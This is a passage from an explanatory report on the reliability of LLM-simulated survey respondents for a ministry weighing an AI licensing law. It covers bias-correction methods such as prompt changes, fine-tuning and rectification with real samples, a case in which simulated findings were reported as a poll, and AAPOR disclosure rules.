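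| Combine several models | Slants peculiar to one model | Slants that the models share |
| Fine-tune on survey data | Wrong answers to questions like those in the data | Wrong answers to new questions |
| Put people in key roles | Unrealistic moves by those actors | The gap between a game and reality |
| Rectify with real answers | Error in the overall figure | Errors within groups and about future events |

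### Changing the prompt

Changing the prompt takes almost no effort, so most analysts will try it first to correct a bias. The best-studied target of such changes is social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that other people would approve of. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (Chapala, Mironov and Deng, 2025) tested four prompt changes on three models. Each model played 5,441 synthetic Americans answering ten questions on subjects such as refugees, gun regulation and health insurance, and the study compared the totals with a 2020 election survey.

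Nine of the questions had an answer that the researchers classified as socially desirable. All three models' answers leaned toward it more than real people's did, by an average of 0.22 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.12 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.19 for GPT-4.1 mini. On a question with one socially desirable option, a gap of 0.20 means that the share of simulated respondents who chose it was 20 percentage points too high. The table shows the average size of the gap, regardless of direction, so a negative change is an improvement.

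| | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap with the original prompt | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Neutral wording in the third person | −0.07 | +0.04 | −0.05 |
| Reversed question (six questions only) | +0.01 | +0.16 | +0.11 |
| Instruction to reason logically | −0.05 | −0.02 | +0.04 |
| Request for sincerity and promise not to judge | −0.04 | +0.02 | +0.07 |

The most successful change was to ask "How would this respondent assess" a policy instead of asking for an opinion directly, and to remove loaded words from some questions. It closed only about a fifth to a quarter of the gap for two models and widened it for the third. The promise not to judge, which pollsters use to put real people at ease, made GPT-4.1 mini worse. Most of these effects might not hold on other questions because so few were tested, but the third-person wording alone reliably narrowed the gap for Llama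 8B and GPT-4.1 mini.

The ministry can't copy this fix directly, because it isn't obvious which answer about an AI law is the socially desirable one. Supporting safety sounds responsible, but so does supporting new medicines and jobs. The socially desirable answer was also the more left-leaning one on all nine questions, so the researchers may have partly measured a political slant. The ministry should choose its wording using one set of questions and test it on another. A prompt can also overcorrect, as the instructions to de-escalate a simulated crisis may do.

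### Combining models or adding people

Averaging several models helps only if their errors point in different directions. If Chapala and colleagues had pooled the three models' answers equally, the average lean would have been (0.22 + 0.12 + 0.19)/3, or about 0.18, worse than the 0.12 from Llama 70B alone. The poll aggregator 50+1 (2026) excludes synthetic polls from its averages partly for this reason. Ordinary pollsters make somewhat different mistakes, so averaging their polls cancels some of the error, whereas synthetic polls often rely on the same public text and earlier polls.

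Comparing several models is more useful for checking whether a result depends on the model than for producing an average. In the data-center study, 20% of simulated residents expected economic benefits with one model and 91% with another, and averaging the two figures would have hidden that difference.

In an exercise, the ministry can replace the model with a person in the role where the ministry's tests found the bias. If simulated companies give in too easily, a former company lawyer could play the company. If the players behave reasonably but every game ends in disaster, a person should referee. The person brings knowledge of budgets, office politics and past disputes that the model may leave out. But people are slower than the model. A hundred twenty-minute games would take more than 33 hours, so the ministry will have fewer runs and noisier results.

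### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, in this case people's traits and survey answers. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuning with prompting on three questions from US surveys. For one, people reported what they had eaten, and the researchers calculated the calories. For the other two, people said whether they lived better than their parents had at the same age, and rated how well Supreme Court justices kept their politics out of major decisions.

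After fine-tuning on earlier answers from the same survey, the models' estimate of the average was off by 7% for calories, 34% for living standards and 63% for the Supreme Court. Only the calorie question had been asked before. Even there, fine-tuning barely beat reusing each person's answer from the previous day, which was off by 8%. A ministry therefore shouldn't expect a model fine-tuned on years of data privacy polls to predict accurately what people think of AI licensing.

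Fine-tuning has one advantage over correcting the total, because it changes the synthetic respondents themselves. If the ministry wants them to answer follow-up questions or hold a town hall, a corrected percentage won't make their answers or discussion more realistic. Krsteski and colleagues recommend fine-tuning for follow-up questions.

### Rectification

Rectification corrects a synthetic estimate with the error measured on a small sample of real people. The ministry asks a random sample of *n* people its question. It also makes a synthetic counterpart of each one, using the same model and prompt as for its *N* other synthetic respondents. It then adds the average gap between the people and their counterparts to the synthetic average:

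rectified estimate = (1/*N*) Σ*ŷᵢ* + (1/*n*) Σ(*yⱼ* − *ŷⱼ*)

Here *ŷ* is a synthetic answer and *y* is a real one, each coded 1 for support and 0 for anything else. Suppose 72% of 10,000 synthetic respondents support the licensing law. Among 100 real people, 58% support it, compared with 70% of their synthetic counterparts. The average gap, *y* − *ŷ*, is 58 − 70 = −12 points, so the rectified estimate is 72 − 12 = 60%.

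The same sum can be written as 58 + (72 − 70). The 58% comes from the real people, and the simulation adds 2 points because the 100 people seem to come from slightly less supportive groups than the population as a whole. If the model is wrong about which groups are more supportive, the 2 points are mostly noise, but they don't bring back the 12-point bias.

The small sample limits the precision of the correction. Suppose that 19 of the synthetic counterparts support the law when the real person doesn't, and 7 oppose it when the real person supports it. The individual gaps have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 0.5/√100, or about 10 points. Adding a million synthetic respondents would hardly change it. The 100 real people alone would have given an estimate of 58%, also with a margin of about 10 points, so the 10,000 synthetic respondents have added no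 precision.

A refined version of the formula multiplies every synthetic answer by a number λ between 0 and 1, chosen to make the margin as small as possible. Setting λ to 0 uses only the real people's answers, and setting it to 1 gives the formula above. In this example the best λ is about 0.5, which gives an estimate of 59% and a margin of 8.6 points, as if the ministry had interviewed 126 people instead of 100. This assumes that people's answers have a correlation of 0.46 with those of their synthetic counterparts. With a correlation of 0.20, as for the digital twins built from 500 survey answers, the equivalent would be 104 interviews.

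Krsteski and colleagues found similarly small gains. They used 100 human answers per question and averaged the results over the three questions. The errors are percentages of the true value, so a 5% error on 60% support would be 3 percentage points.

| How the model produced the answers | Error uncorrected | Error with λ = 1 | Error with the best λ | Gain over 100 people alone, with the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
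| Fine-tuned on the same survey | 35% | 7% | 3% | 2% |
| Fine-tuned on other survey questions | 86% | 19% | 3% | under 2% |
| Prompted with demographic facts | 56% | 11% | 4% | 4% |
| Prompted with a persona based on earlier answers | 51% | 9% | 5% | 7% |

With the best λ, rectification brought the average error to about 5% or less, regardless of how the model had produced the answers. Most of this accuracy came from the 100 people's answers. The best λ averaged between 0.05 and 0.3, depending on the question, so the final estimates relied only lightly on the simulation. The last column shows how many more people a pollster would have needed to get the same precision using human answers alone. The largest gain was 14%, for the question about calories. With λ fixed at 1, the results were less precise than the human answers alone, as if the researchers had interviewed only 57 to 68 people.

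If human answers are scarce, most of them should go to rectification. When 1,000 answers from the diet survey were divided between fine-tuning and rectification, the error was lowest with 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for rectification. The same answers can't be used for both, because a model will probably match answers it was trained on unusually well, which would make the measured gap too small. Krsteski and colleagues describe the 200/800 split as a rough guide because it comes from one survey.

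Estimates for individual groups can still be wrong when the overall estimate is right. When the researchers applied one overall correction to everyone in the diet survey, the error fell in six of the seven groups they examined but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. In the earlier licensing example, the errors for conservatives and liberals cancelled out in the total, so correcting the total would leave both errors in place. The ministry would have to correct each group separately, using about 100 people per group for a 10-point margin of error.

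Rectifying is also different from adding synthetic respondents to a real sample. Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls* reports that the Public Sentiment Institute "boosted" a sample of 373 real people with 114 AI agents. If 45% of the people and 70% of the agents in such a poll supported a law, the combined figure would be 51%, an apparent majority that exists only because of the agents.

### Events that haven't happened

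Rectification needs answers from real people. The ministry can ask 100 people today whether they support the law, but it can't ask how they reacted to an accident that hasn't happened.

A model's error in estimating people's current opinions is a poor guide to its error in predicting their reactions, which models often exaggerate. Suppose simulated support rises from 72% to 90% after a simulated accident, and the ministry subtracts the same 12 points it subtracts today to get 78%. If a real accident would raise support only from 60% to 65%, the simulation's error has grown from 12 points to 25, and the corrected figure is still 13 points too high.

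The ministry could ask people to imagine the accident, or show a random half of them a mock news report, and then use their answers to correct the simulated ones. The result would describe how people respond to an imagined event or a single article, which may differ from how they respond to weeks of coverage and a victim from their own town. There is usually no large group of similar governments or companies from which to draw a random sample.

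The ministry can write the questionnaire and arrange access to a panel in advance. If an accident happens, it can interview 100 people within days and use their answers to correct the simulation.

### The Axios story

A corrected estimate can still mislead people if they don't know where it came from. Axios' *Olivia Walton* (2026), an interview with the founder of a maternal health center, reported that findings by a company called Aaru "show that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses". Aaru had simulated those people. Axios later updated the story to describe Aaru as "an AI simulation research firm" and added an editor's note about the change, but it kept the phrase "a majority of people".

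The confusion started with the sponsor. The press release from Heartland Forward (2026) called the work a poll and described it as "surveying general-population adults", although the same sentence used the term "simulation-based". Heartland Forward's summary of results, *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), opened with what "nearly 9 in 10 Americans (88%)" think and explained the simulation only at the end. It also claimed that Aaru's approach, unlike traditional polling, wasn't subject to factors such as bias.

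These figures may be right, but neither document reports a comparison with real people's answers to the same questions. The majorities were 52.6% for physicians and 52.1% for nurses, so neither would be a majority if the figures were 3 points too high. The summary also reported that 51.1% of Black respondents and 28.8% of white respondents were extremely concerned. The real gap may well be large, but Smith found that synthetic respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups.

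A later story also left out the correction. Twelve days after the first story, Axios' *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality* (2026) repeated that 88% of Americans recognize the problem as serious, without mentioning a simulation. Journalists copy the sentence that contains the number, so that sentence has to include the word "simulated" or "predicted".

### What to report

In May, a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional association for US pollsters, published rules for such cases in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026). When AI acts as a respondent, researchers must disclose this, describe what the AI did, say whether and how people checked it, and give the number of human respondents, even if it is zero. They shouldn't call data that AI created a "poll" or "survey", or call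 synthetic respondents "participants". The task force proposed its required disclosures as changes to AAPOR's code of ethics, and in June members adopted an amended version of the code, *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (AAPOR, 2026).

For studies that others should be able to reproduce, Rothschild and colleagues also ask for the model version, dates, settings, prompts and known biases. Their rules cover surveys, so a policy exercise needs a few additions. The ministry's report could include these entries:

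| Item | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Model and date | Exact version, used December 1–3, web search off |
| Prompts | Every persona, instruction and question, in an appendix |
| Number of runs | 20 scenarios with 9 runs each, 4 of them unusable |
| Spread | Severe endings in 20% to 75% of runs, depending on the scenario |
| Real people | Random sample of 100, interviewed November 24–28 |
| Human review | Two people scored 60 of the stories |
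| Failed checks | Support 12 points too high before correction; repealing the law also reduced accidents |

The list of failed checks will be the hardest part to publish and is probably the most useful to a reader. It should include failures that the ministry fixed, since the same fix may not work on the next question.

Rothschild and colleagues advise against reporting the number of AI respondents, because it is a poor indicator of quality. Printing "10,000 respondents" next to the result would suggest a precision that the simulation doesn't have. The methods should still give the number of runs, to help readers judge the noise. A simulated result can have a margin of error only if it has been rectified, because the margin comes mainly from the real respondents.

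The wording should make the source clear even when someone quotes a single sentence. The ministry could write "A simulation corrected with 100 interviews predicts 60% support, with a margin of about 10 points" instead of "60% of the public supports the law." If companies sue in 45 of 100 runs, it should write that they sued in 45% of simulated runs, not that there is a 45% chance of a lawsuit. Gallup, which is studying simulated responses, has promised never to present them in language that implies it measured people directly.

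### When to use a simulation

A simulation is most useful when someone can check each item it produces. Suppose a simulated owner of a five-person company objects that the license fee is the same for small firms as for large ones. An official can check this against the draft law in a few minutes. If it is true, the objection matters even though no real person has made it yet. A list of simulated objections can't show how many people would object, and it may omit common objections because simulated answers vary too little.

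Synthetic respondents are also useful for preparing a real survey. Rothschild and colleagues suggest having them fill in the questionnaire first to find confusing questions and faulty branching. Gligorić, in *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, adds that they could help researchers decide whom to ask and in what order. Mistakes at this stage do little harm because real people answer the final version.

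A simulation shouldn't inform a decision if nobody has compared the number it depends on with real answers, or if the known error is large enough to change the decision. If the ministry will proceed only with majority support, a simulated 60% with a 10-point margin of error isn't enough, because real support could be about 50%. Reducing the margin to 3 points would require surveying about 1,100 real people, and the synthetic respondents would then add very little.

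A simulation also cannot replace a public consultation, however accurate it is. Two researchers writing for the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy in Singapore point out that people who learn that a model predicted their views may reasonably ask whether anyone heard them. A small company that would have to pay for an AI license can fairly expect to be asked, even if the ministry has already guessed its answer.
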